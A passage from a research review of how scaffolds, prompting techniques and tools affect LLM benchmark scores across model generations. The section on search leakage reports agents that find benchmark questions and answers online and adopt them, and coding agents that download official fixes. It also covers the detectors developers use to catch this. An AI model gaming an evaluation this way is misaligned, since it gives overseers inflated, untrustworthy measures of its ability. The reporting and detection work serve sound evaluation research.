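| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.7% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 13.0% | 13.3% |

With GPT-4o, Agentless led SWE-agent by 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but here it leads by 1.7, about 11% of the original lead. With the other three models, it trails SWE-agent. However, Zhang and colleagues tested Agentless's fixed sequence without its test-time scaling. They had it write a single patch and left out the step that selects among candidates, because adapting that step to the new projects would have taken too much work. The result fits the idea that much of the original lead came from choosing among 40 patches, though the harder tasks also brought all the scores closer together.

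Agentless also did about equally well with all four models, between 11.3% and 13.3%, whereas SWE-agent's scores ranged from 10.0% to 17.7%. This fits the bitter lesson's prediction for a fixed sequence, but a simpler problem, invalid patches, also contributed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only 68% of the patches from Agentless could be applied to the code, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. Of the patches that could be applied, 17% of Claude's and 13% of GPT-4o's succeeded. As in Bölük's experiment, a poor fit between a model and an edit format can look like a failure of the whole scaffold.

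### A model trained on SWE-agent's runs

Developers can also train a model on logs of successful runs so that it learns the scaffold's behavior. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting gains carry over to other programming tasks. Their experiments involve both trained weights and scaffolds, so either could cause a failure to transfer.

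One of the models Shibaev and colleagues tested was SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that other researchers had fine-tuned on logs of agents fixing issues. They gave it 359 methods to write for Django. For each one, they provided a description and the rest of the file, then ran Django's own tests on the result. They chose Django because many of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from it, so a general improvement ought to show up there.

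They also ran the tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold with a ten-step limit, so the effect of training can be compared with and without the scaffold.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Method generation, SWE-agent | Method generation, no scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 8.6% | 64.1% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% | 39.6% | 66.6% |
| Gain from training | 33.2 | 31.0 | 2.5 |

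Nearly all of the gain carried over to the new task when the model used the scaffold, but almost none did without it. The simplest explanation is that training had mainly taught the model to operate a scaffold. The original model could already write most of the methods, but it could rarely do so through SWE-agent in ten steps.

The trained model still did better without the scaffold. When Shibaev and colleagues raised the limit to 75 steps, its score inside SWE-agent rose from 39.6% to 63.5%, just below the 66.6% it reached on its own, so the step limit had apparently caused most of the gap. The comparison also favours the version without a scaffold, because that prompt contained the relevant file, whereas the agent received only the file's location and had to open it. With the location given, the scaffold's tools for exploring a project were of little use. The original model was not tested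 with 75 steps, so some of the 31-point gain may reflect only faster use of the tools.

Training made the model slightly worse at other tasks. Its score fell from 60.2% to 55.2% on completing half-written methods and from 47.4% to 40.1% on repairing broken ones. It also lost 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. Across seven models that developers had trained for SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of 28 such comparisons. Shibaev and colleagues ran each test only once and warn against reading much into small differences.

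Training made the 7-billion-parameter version far more dependent on its scaffold. Its score inside SWE-agent rose from 0% to 24.5%, but its score without the scaffold fell from 52.9% to 5.9%. In 113 cases that the original model had solved, the trained model wrapped its answer in the markup it had learned for agent runs, which the test program could not read.

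## Prompting techniques retested on stronger models

Developers change whole scaffolds so often that it is hard to test the same one on several generations of models. But many scaffolds include simple prompting techniques, such as telling the model to reason step by step, review its answer or debate with copies of itself. Researchers can test the same technique on one model after another and measure how the gain changes.

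To compare a prompting technique's effect on an old and a new model, researchers need scores for each model with and without the technique. Leaderboards seldom include all four scores, because developers often enter a new model with a new scaffold. A high score for that combination doesn't show how the old technique would have affected the new model.

A prompting technique may help a newer model less because the model has learned in training to do the same thing without the prompt. The technique may also interfere with what the new model does by default and make its results worse. Sometimes the gain came mostly from extra computation. Such a gain may persist on new models, but it disappears when the model gets the same computing budget without the technique.

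### Step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before answering, so that it can use each step as input for the next. Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022. They put worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. Others soon found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" often worked without examples.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retested both versions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using three small models from 2024. Mathstral was trained specifically for mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model that is good at reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model with no such specialisation.

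| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The phrase added 14 points for Llama, which sometimes gives an answer before its reasoning. The other two models, which already write out their steps, gained about 2 points each. Worked examples helped Llama but lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Mathstral scored up to 85.5% with examples it had generated itself, which suggests that most of the drop came from imitating the dataset's style.

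The paper gives Qwen's best score with dataset examples as 83.4%, but its table includes 87.6%, so the examples may lower Qwen's score by only one point. The score also depends heavily on how answers are extracted. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer format and 86.9% when the researchers prompted the model again for just the final number.

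Pushkin and colleagues point out that developers still use worked examples as the standard baseline for new models. A new technique with no effect on Mathstral could therefore appear to gain almost 10 points over that baseline.

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared techniques across successive models more directly. They had three pairs of older and newer models write 195 Python functions from open-source projects, three times each. The table shows how many more or fewer functions the models solved with each technique than with a plain request, first for the older model and then for the newer one. The contrastive prompt combines an instruction to reason step by step with two correct examples and two wrong ones.

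| Models | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | +8.3 → +2.3 | −1.0 → −1.7 | +6.7 → +7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | −4.0 → +1.7 | −2.3 → −1.0 | −3.7 → +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral Large | +7.3 → +9.3 | +6.7 → −3.0 | +4.3 → +9.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models have internalised the benefits of structured prompts. Plain examples did help GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o at least as much. Step-by-step prompting helped neither model, so there was no gain that could shrink. Each of these effects amounts to fewer than ten functions, so differences of a few functions could be chance. The two Mistral models also differ in size, with one many times larger than the other.

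Step-by-step prompting may suit other kinds of work better. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* analysed over 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found large benefits mainly in maths and logic. But the technique can still help newer models outside those fields. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a reasoning prompt improved DeepSeek-V4's answers on a moderately hard level of a spatial test, while GPT-4o and Gemini did worse on the harder levels.

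At the hardest level, the prompt made 11 of 13 models worse at producing valid JSON, the structured format the test required. Mistral 7B's share of valid answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Some of this harm probably occurred because the response length was strictly limited and the written reasoning used up space the models needed for the answer.

### Shorter reasoning on two models

A limit on response length can also make a technique look better than it is. *RCCM* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with Chain of Draft, which asks for very brief steps. On 120 maths problems, switching to Chain of Draft raised the number of correct answers from 83 to 98 for Phi-4 Mini Reasoning but lowered it from 88 to 56 for Qwen2.5 7B. The switch corrected 20 of Phi's wrong answers and made 5 of its correct ones wrong, compared with 5 corrected and 37 made wrong for Qwen.

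They investigated Phi's gain using a similar prompt that asked for at most three short lines of reasoning. On 60 of the problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, Phi's score rose from 28 to 40. The whole net gain came from 13 problems that Phi now finished but had previously run out of tokens on. On 60 other problems, the shorter prompt gained an average of 18.3 points over three rounds of testing, but only 6.7 points when the limit was doubled. Raising the limit could therefore have produced much of the gain without the prompt.

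Qwen, by contrast, typically responded to the same instruction with only about four tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning, and its accuracy fell by more than 50 points. Telling Qwen2.5 to reason step by step added only 2 points in the GSM8K test because the model now reasons by default. The prompt had become nearly unnecessary, although the reasoning itself was as useful as ever.

### Medprompt's examples, reasoning and votes

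Microsoft researchers built Medprompt in 2023 to improve GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. For each new question, it does the following:

1. It searches a collection of solved questions for the most similar ones and adds them to the prompt.
2. It includes step-by-step explanations for these examples. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in advance, and the researchers discarded those that led to a wrong answer.
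3. It asks the question several times with the answer choices in a different order and submits the most common answer.

On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.4% with five examples and 90.2% with Medprompt, so errors fell by almost half.

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Given only the question, o1-preview scored 96.0% and cost less than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. It also did better on eight of the nine exams and subject tests the paper compared.

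This is the kind of comparison a leaderboard makes, in which a new model without the technique beats an old model with it. Nori and colleagues tested the technique's parts separately on o1-preview to see whether the technique itself still helped. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered the model's MedQA score, and examples were neutral or harmful on most other tests. OpenAI advises against prompting o1-preview to reason step by step, because training has already taught it to do so. Voting still improved results on every benchmark, but it required several runs per question.

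Medprompt's voting still helped o1-preview by using more computation, but its examples lowered accuracy. Its reasoning prompts were no longer needed because the model had been trained to reason. Telling o1-preview to think for longer also raised its accuracy. However, MedQA left little room for improvement, since some of its questions have wrong or ambiguous answers and o1-preview may already have been close to the highest possible score.

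The full Medprompt technique remained useful for cheaper models. On the 1,273 MedQA questions, GPT-4o reached about 88% accuracy for roughly $5 with a few examples in the prompt, and about 92% for roughly $50 with Medprompt.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In self-correction, a model answers a question, criticises its answer and then writes a new one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a typical prompt for the last step. It contains the question, the first answer and the critique, with an instruction to fix any errors identified in the critique and otherwise keep the original logic.

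*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. Self-correction had seemed promising because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

The formula from *TransHarness* applies here too. If a review fixes 20% of a model's wrong answers but makes 5% of its correct ones wrong, the review stops helping once the model is right 80% of the time.

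Newer results also show little benefit from review alone. On 500 maths problems, Zhang and Zhang found that a prompt with a checking step changed the scores of three small models by −1.2, −0.6 and +4.0 points compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and the 4-point gain was not statistically significant. In Wang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment, much stronger models gained far more from repeated revision when they had tests to check their work against.

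Despite the weak results, models can notice mistakes in some settings. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. Many models corrected the errors within the same response, including models without special training for long reasoning. Continuing from a faulty step is a different task from reviewing a finished answer, which may partly explain why these results differ from those of Huang and colleagues.

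Developers have since tried to strengthen this ability through training. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning to teach models to check and correct themselves. The original prompt was unreliable, but training could improve the behaviour it was meant to produce.

### Debate against independent votes

Debate uses other copies of the model to find errors. In one version, from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), one copy defends an answer, a second is told to disagree, and a third decides which of them is right. In another version, based on 2023 work by Du and colleagues, several copies answer independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

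*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) retested the second version on small models, with three agents debating for three rounds. Compared with one agent answering once, debate added 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 5.7 on a test of common sense. But a debate of this size produces nine answers, and it had no advantage on any task over a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

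In the debates, teams of different models corrected 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. However, voting used the computation at least as well. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because every agent had to reread the others' answers in each round.

Giving one agent a larger budget can serve the same purpose as adding more agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents do better than multi-agent systems on questions with several linked steps when both can use the same number of thinking tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) lists several similar findings and one study with the opposite result, in which each agent had its own context instead of sharing one.

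### Dividing a task among agents

Agents can also split up the work instead of all answering the same question. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools and step limit.

Averaged over all benchmarks and types of team, the relative effect of using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3%, but individual results varied widely. On a financial research benchmark, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%, while single agents scored 34.9%. One agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Scores rose for models from all three companies, from 46.5% to 79% for OpenAI's, from 28% to 74% for Google's and from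 28% to 63.6% for Anthropic's.

Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft. The single agent scored 56.8%, while the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a wall, for example, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only one agent did necessary work.

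Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents tend to become harmful once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. If so, improving models would gradually make teams useless on any fixed benchmark. But their results include exceptions. On a set of office tasks where single agents scored 62.9%, teams whose agents debated scored 3.5 points higher. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored only 34.4%, yet teams with a coordinator scored 6.6 points lower. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model.

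Extra computation may also explain part of the financial result. The teams took 58% to 515% more turns than single agents, although the maximum number of steps was the same. Kim and colleagues did not compare the teams with a vote among several complete attempts by one agent using the same total computation. The closest they came was testing *independent* teams, whose agents work separately before the system combines their results. Even these teams beat the single agent by 57% on the financial tasks.

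### Scaffold parts removed after an upgrade

Developers of agents for long tasks have also described which parts they dropped when a better model arrived. An engineer at Anthropic describes a scaffold for building complete applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early near its perceived context limit, so the scaffold periodically replaced the agent with a new one that had an empty context and notes on the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, so the engineer removed these resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to argue that assumptions about a model's weaknesses can go out of date.

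The scaffold for Opus 4.5 had three agents. A planner turned a short request into a full specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator used a browser to test the running application after each feature. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer let the generator build everything in one continuous session, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours.

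The other two parts, the planner and the evaluator, were kept. Without the planner, the generator built simpler applications with fewer features. The evaluator was moved to the end of the build. It was unnecessary for tasks Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones. In a test build of a music production program, it found that users could not move clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record anything.

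In an earlier attempt to simplify the scaffold, the engineer cut many parts at once. The simplified version performed worse than the original, and the engineer could not tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing parts one at a time worked better.

These accounts cover real scaffolds and long tasks, which most prompting experiments do not. But the evidence is one developer's judgement of a few applications, without repeated runs or scores. The engineer does not report a build in which Opus 4.6 kept the feature-by-feature structure, so readers cannot tell whether that structure had become useless, harmful or just not worth its cost.

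### Why an obsolete technique may have been a real improvement

When a technique stops helping, it takes separate evidence to show that its original gain came from fitting one model or benchmark, because training may have built something that was useful everywhere into later models. The clearest case is step-by-step reasoning, which developers trained later models to do by default. Qwen's accuracy collapsed when a prompt made it stop reasoning this way. Silver and colleagues' findings also suggest that training for long reasoning strengthens abilities that earlier models already had.

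A better test of fitting keeps the old model and changes the tasks. Nori and colleagues ran such a test on Medprompt, although they present it mainly as a check on o1-preview. They tested the models on 275 questions, left in Japanese, from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which took place after Medprompt was published.

| Exam | GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | Gain | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
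| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 81.4% | 90.2% | 8.8 | 47% |
| Japanese exam | 87.3% | 92.7% | 5.4 | 43% |

On the second exam, Medprompt retained 61% of its gain and closed almost as large a share of the gap to a perfect score as it had on MedQA. This is evidence that the gain did not depend on MedQA's particular questions. The estimate is rough, because a 5.4-point gain on 275 questions is about 15 answers. Both exams also use multiple-choice questions about medicine, so the result doesn't show whether Medprompt would help with other work. OpenAI's o1-preview later made most of the technique unnecessary.

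Debate needs a different test because it still outperformed a single answer in 2026. But independent votes provide the same gain with less compute, and this could have been true of the older models as well. Anthropic's context resets can't be judged without evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 performed with and without them on several kinds of long task, and that evidence is missing. Anthropic removed the resets for Opus 4.5, which shows only that the newer model could manage without them.

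## Tools whose gains carried over widely

Many prompting techniques lost value once developers trained models to do the same thing by default. Tools have a better chance of lasting, because they supply things that aren't in the model at all. Three kinds recur in the scaffolds described so far:

- Code execution provides exact computation. A model predicts the digits of a long multiplication and may get some wrong, whereas a Python interpreter calculates them. Faulty code also produces an error message that the model can learn from.
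- A command shell with files provides lasting state. An agent can save notes or edit a project and return to them long after the text has left its context. It also sees the effects of its actions, such as a failing test.
- Search or retrieval provides information that was missing from the training data or that the model remembers poorly.

### Python programs instead of arithmetic

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write its reasoning as a short Python program, which an interpreter ran to get the answer. They tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on 13 problem sets covering maths, symbolic reasoning and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. PAL beat step-by-step prompting with the same model on all 13.

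On GSM8K, the school maths problems from the prompting experiments, PAL scored 72.0% and step-by-step prompting 65.6%. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, PAL's score fell to 61.2% and step-by-step prompting's to 23.1%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's written reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so most of the failures came from the arithmetic.

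The code format alone did not explain the gain. When Codex had to write the program and work out its result without an interpreter, it solved only 23.2% of the GSM8K problems. Adding the interpreter raised this by almost 49 points, but the practical gain was 6.4 points, because someone without an interpreter would use step-by-step prompting instead. In earlier work, an ordinary calculator had added only 2.3 points for Codex.

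Extra computation could produce some of that gain without an interpreter. When each final answer was chosen by a vote among 40 answers, PAL's lead on GSM8K fell to 2.4 points (80.4% against 78.0%). Better training has also made up for the lack of an interpreter. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B solved 88.6% of GSM8K without one, well above PAL's score.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the use of code from calculations to actions. Agents usually request one tool at a time, in plain text or JSON. The paper's method, CodeAct, has the model write Python that can call several tools, store the results in variables and repeat a step for every item in a list.

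"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared code, text and JSON as formats for an agent's actions, using 17 models and 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and web browsing. The tools were the same in each format, and the prompts contained no demonstrations. Code was best or tied for best with 12 of the 17 models. A late 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON.

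On a simpler test where each task needed only one tool call, the same GPT-4 model did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%), so the advantage of code seems to come from combining tools. The results for the eight open models are not very informative, because none solved more than 16% of the 82 tasks in any format.

Both methods could also lower the scores of weak models. Claude Instant solved 20.7% of the multi-tool tasks with code and 31.7% with JSON. Text-davinci-001, an early general-purpose OpenAI model with poor coding ability, did worse with PAL than with step-by-step prompting, while its two successors did better with PAL.

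### Wikipedia searches that helped and hurt

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022; not the group behind Harness-Bench) introduced ReAct, the pattern behind many of today's agent loops, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. They tested it mainly with Google's PaLM-540B on four benchmarks: HotpotQA, a fact-checking test, a text game set in a household, and a simulated online shop. For the first two, the model could search Wikipedia by page name and look up a phrase within a page.

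| Method | HotpotQA | Fact-checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step prompting, no search | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| ReAct, with search | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Vote among 21 step-by-step answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Best combination of ReAct and voting | 35.1% | 64.6% |

Search helped with fact-checking but slightly lowered the HotpotQA score. Each search returned only the first five sentences of a page, or a list of similar page names if the page did not exist. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of failed HotpotQA attempts and found that 23% involved an empty or useless search result, from which the model often struggled to recover. Another 47% involved reasoning errors, including repeating the same step in a loop. Without search, invented facts caused 56% of the failures.

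The combinations let the agent use search and its own knowledge at different times. The one that did best on HotpotQA searched first and fell back on voting if it found no answer within seven steps. The one that did best on fact-checking voted first and searched only if fewer than half of the votes agreed. Both beat voting alone, so even this crude search tool helped when the agent could also answer without it.

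A better search tool or query can change the result completely, as it did for the George Litto question. A badly designed tool can be worse than none, as was the SWE-agent search tool that showed results one at a time.

The best-known ReAct result, a rise from 45% to 71% in the household game, is not evidence about tools, because both agents could take the same actions and only one wrote out its reasoning.

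### What a command shell adds

The value of a shell is harder to measure, because a model cannot attempt most agent tasks without one or something similar. Mini-SWE-agent's results suggest that a shell is enough for much of the work on SWE-bench, but they do not show how much the shell adds.

GPT-4o solved more tasks with Agentless than with SWE-agent, even though Agentless runs the tests itself and doesn't give the model a shell. A fixed program can therefore provide some of what a shell offers, such as feedback from running code.

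A shell can also hinder a model. In the tests by Shibaev and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote most of the Django methods without a scaffold but few of them within SWE-agent's ten-step limit.

The three kinds of tool also overlap. An agent with a shell can run Python, and it can search the web if its container has internet access. A scaffold with one tool may therefore offer the benefits of all three, so counting tools is a poor way to compare scaffolds.

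### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Recent models still gain from tools on difficult questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many other contributors. Its designers wanted questions that a quick internet search could not answer, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

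The table compares each model's scores with and without tools. The Claude figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's own report. The DeepSeek figures are self-reported and listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quote the scores for xAI's Grok 4 in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch themselves, on 149 questions related to medicine.

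| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 11% |

All four models gained, and the gains do not shrink steadily as the models get stronger. However, the gains are not comparable in size between rows. Claude could search the web, open pages and run code, Tongyi's gain comes from web search alone, and DeepSeek's report does not specify its tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* also warns that published scores often mix the full exam with its text-only part, on which models tend to score higher.

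These comparisons usually change several things at once. Claude's run with tools could use up to 3 million tokens per question, and the scaffold compressed the context every 50,000 tokens. Some of the gain may come from that extra computation, and the scores don't separate the effect of search from that of running code.

### Training a model to use the tool

Tools may transfer so well because developers now train models to use them. The survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues reports that models increasingly learn planning, tool use and error recovery in training. If every developer trains its models to search, a search tool will help all of those models, but it might do little for a model without that training.

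Researchers can partly separate the two effects by testing a trained model with its tools switched off. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did this with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. They trained it to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system, as follows:

1. The model inserts possible tool calls into ordinary text, guided by a few examples.
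2. A program runs the calls and keeps those whose results make the following words easier to predict.
3. The model trains on the text with the remaining calls included.

On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, the original model scored 7.5%. The trained model scored 14.8% with tool calls disabled and 40.4% with them enabled. Training alone added 7.3 points, and the calls, mostly to the calculator, added another 25.6. The second gain also depended on training, because the model had learned to make the calls during it.

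The benefit depended on the tool and the size of the model. In a test with the calculator, Wikipedia search and question-answering system, models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little from any tool except the Wikipedia search. On German questions about an English text, training lowered GPT-J's score from 16.5% to 11.9%, and the translator raised it only to 13.5%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a recent agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. They tested it and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model it was trained from, on six sets of medical questions. The last column shows how often the agent found a page that gave away the answer, which matters for an objection discussed later.

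| Questions | Original model | Trained, no search | Trained, with search | Gain from search | Answers leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 83.6% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 70.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 89.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 21.8% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 12.8% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
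| Medbullets | 67.5% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |

Training alone raised scores by an average of 4.1 points, and adding search raised them by another 7.4. On MedQA and Medbullets, training contributed more than search. The original model was not tested with search, so the table doesn't show how much search would have helped without training.

ReAct's results with smaller models suggest that it might have gained much less. When Yao and colleagues used only prompts, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA with the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct was the best of the four.

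Models don't always need training for a particular tool, though. Codex could use PAL from a few examples because it already wrote Python well. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the closed models for JSON calls, yet seven of the nine did best with code on the multi-tool tasks. General coding skill seems to be enough for using an interpreter, but a model couldn't rely on it for an unusual tool with its own command language.

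### Answers that agents find online

Another objection is that search can find the benchmark's own questions, often with their answers, because popular test questions are posted on data-sharing sites, exam-preparation pages and forums. In one run, Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer to a question on Chegg, a study-help website, and adopted it instead of continuing its own reasoning.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of leakage and detect each in a different way:

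- The search results include pages related to the benchmark. A program looks for dataset names and known exam sites in the web addresses.
- The agent opens a page that contains the question or its source, but not the answer. A program measures the longest passage that the page and the question have in common.
- The agent opens a page that gives away the answer. A language model judges whether it does. In a check against human labels on Medbullets, this method found 83.3% of such cases and raised no false alarms.

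The paper concludes that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%, and that the effect is largest on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Search added 9.4 points on those questions, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

MedXpertQA provides stronger evidence that search helps for reasons other than leaked answers. Search raised the agent's score by 12.2 points, but the detector found that the agent had retrieved leaked answers to only 23 of the 2,450 questions. Even if the detector missed several times as many leaks as it found, most of the gain would remain.

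MedMCQA had far more leakage. The agent answered about 97.5% of questions correctly when it had found the answer online, compared with about 86.5% when it had found neither the question nor the answer. If the two groups were equally difficult, leakage raised the overall score by roughly

0.24 × 11 ≈ 3 percentage points

out of a gain from search of 14.9. The groups may well differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate.

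Leakage also depends on the agent, so a low rate for one doesn't mean the benchmark is safe for another. Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers to under 3% of the MedQA questions, but Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

Search is meant to find answers, so it can be hard to decide what counts as a leak. A textbook page that explains a fact is a legitimate source, unlike a copy of the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports web searches for 513 MMLU questions. The correct answer appeared somewhere in the results for 25.3% of them, but only 13.8% also had enough of the question's wording in the results to count as contaminated.

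Developers have begun to check for leakage in their own results. When testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every run for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. This can slightly understate an agent's ability, because it might have solved some of those questions without the leaked answers.

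Anthropic (2026) also lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector found three more cases of cheating. Three questions out of 2,500 are worth only 0.12 points, but the correction excludes cases the earlier detector had already caught, and a blocklist cannot include pages that nobody has noticed.

Liu and Han found the same problem in coding agents, where models with web access downloaded the official fixes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend running agents in closed environments, publishing their search logs and using private or newly generated questions. A closed environment with a fixed collection of documents would also make comparisons fairer, because agents could still search but could not find the test.

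### The same tools with different instructions

In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview tools including search and code execution, the same basic functions as in ReAct and PAL in 2022. The instructions around these tools have varied much more. PAL used one Python interpreter for all 13 sets of problems but changed the examples for each kind of problem, such as maths, dates and counting objects. ReAct used new demonstrations for each benchmark, and for each of the six types of task in the household game.

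Those demonstrations may have mattered more than ReAct's general method of alternating reasoning with actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that success in the household game came mainly from how closely the examples resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could affect the results. An agent that depends on such close examples needs new ones for each kind of task.

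Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' scaffold search, the evolved tools improved performance while the evolved system prompt reduced it. A likely reason is that prompts often contain assumptions about a particular benchmark, while a tool such as an interpreter does not.

Controlled comparisons such as PAL's are stronger evidence for these tools than popularity is. Developers copy one another's designs and mostly test agents on tasks that require commands, files or research, so a tool can appear in every successful scaffold because the benchmarks require it. PAL compared its method with step-by-step prompting, which could also solve many of the same problems.

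How much a tool helps still depends partly on its instructions. Gao and colleagues removed the comments from PAL's example programs and replaced the descriptive variable names with random characters. These changes don't affect how Python runs the programs, but the model's accuracy on questions about dates and coloured objects fell below that of step-by-step prompting without an interpreter.

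## Puzzle and game scaffolds on unseen tasks

Unlike most benchmarks described so far, the ARC-AGI puzzles and games include tasks hidden from the people who build scaffolds. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs them, publishes some tasks and holds back two sets. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending those tasks to the companies' servers, and gives only a few trusted parties access to the private set. A score on hidden tasks shows whether a scaffold's gain extends beyond the tasks its developers could study.

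ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* shows how much this can matter by reporting scores on both kinds of task from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ryan Greenblatt's method, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-4o baseline | 9% | 5% |

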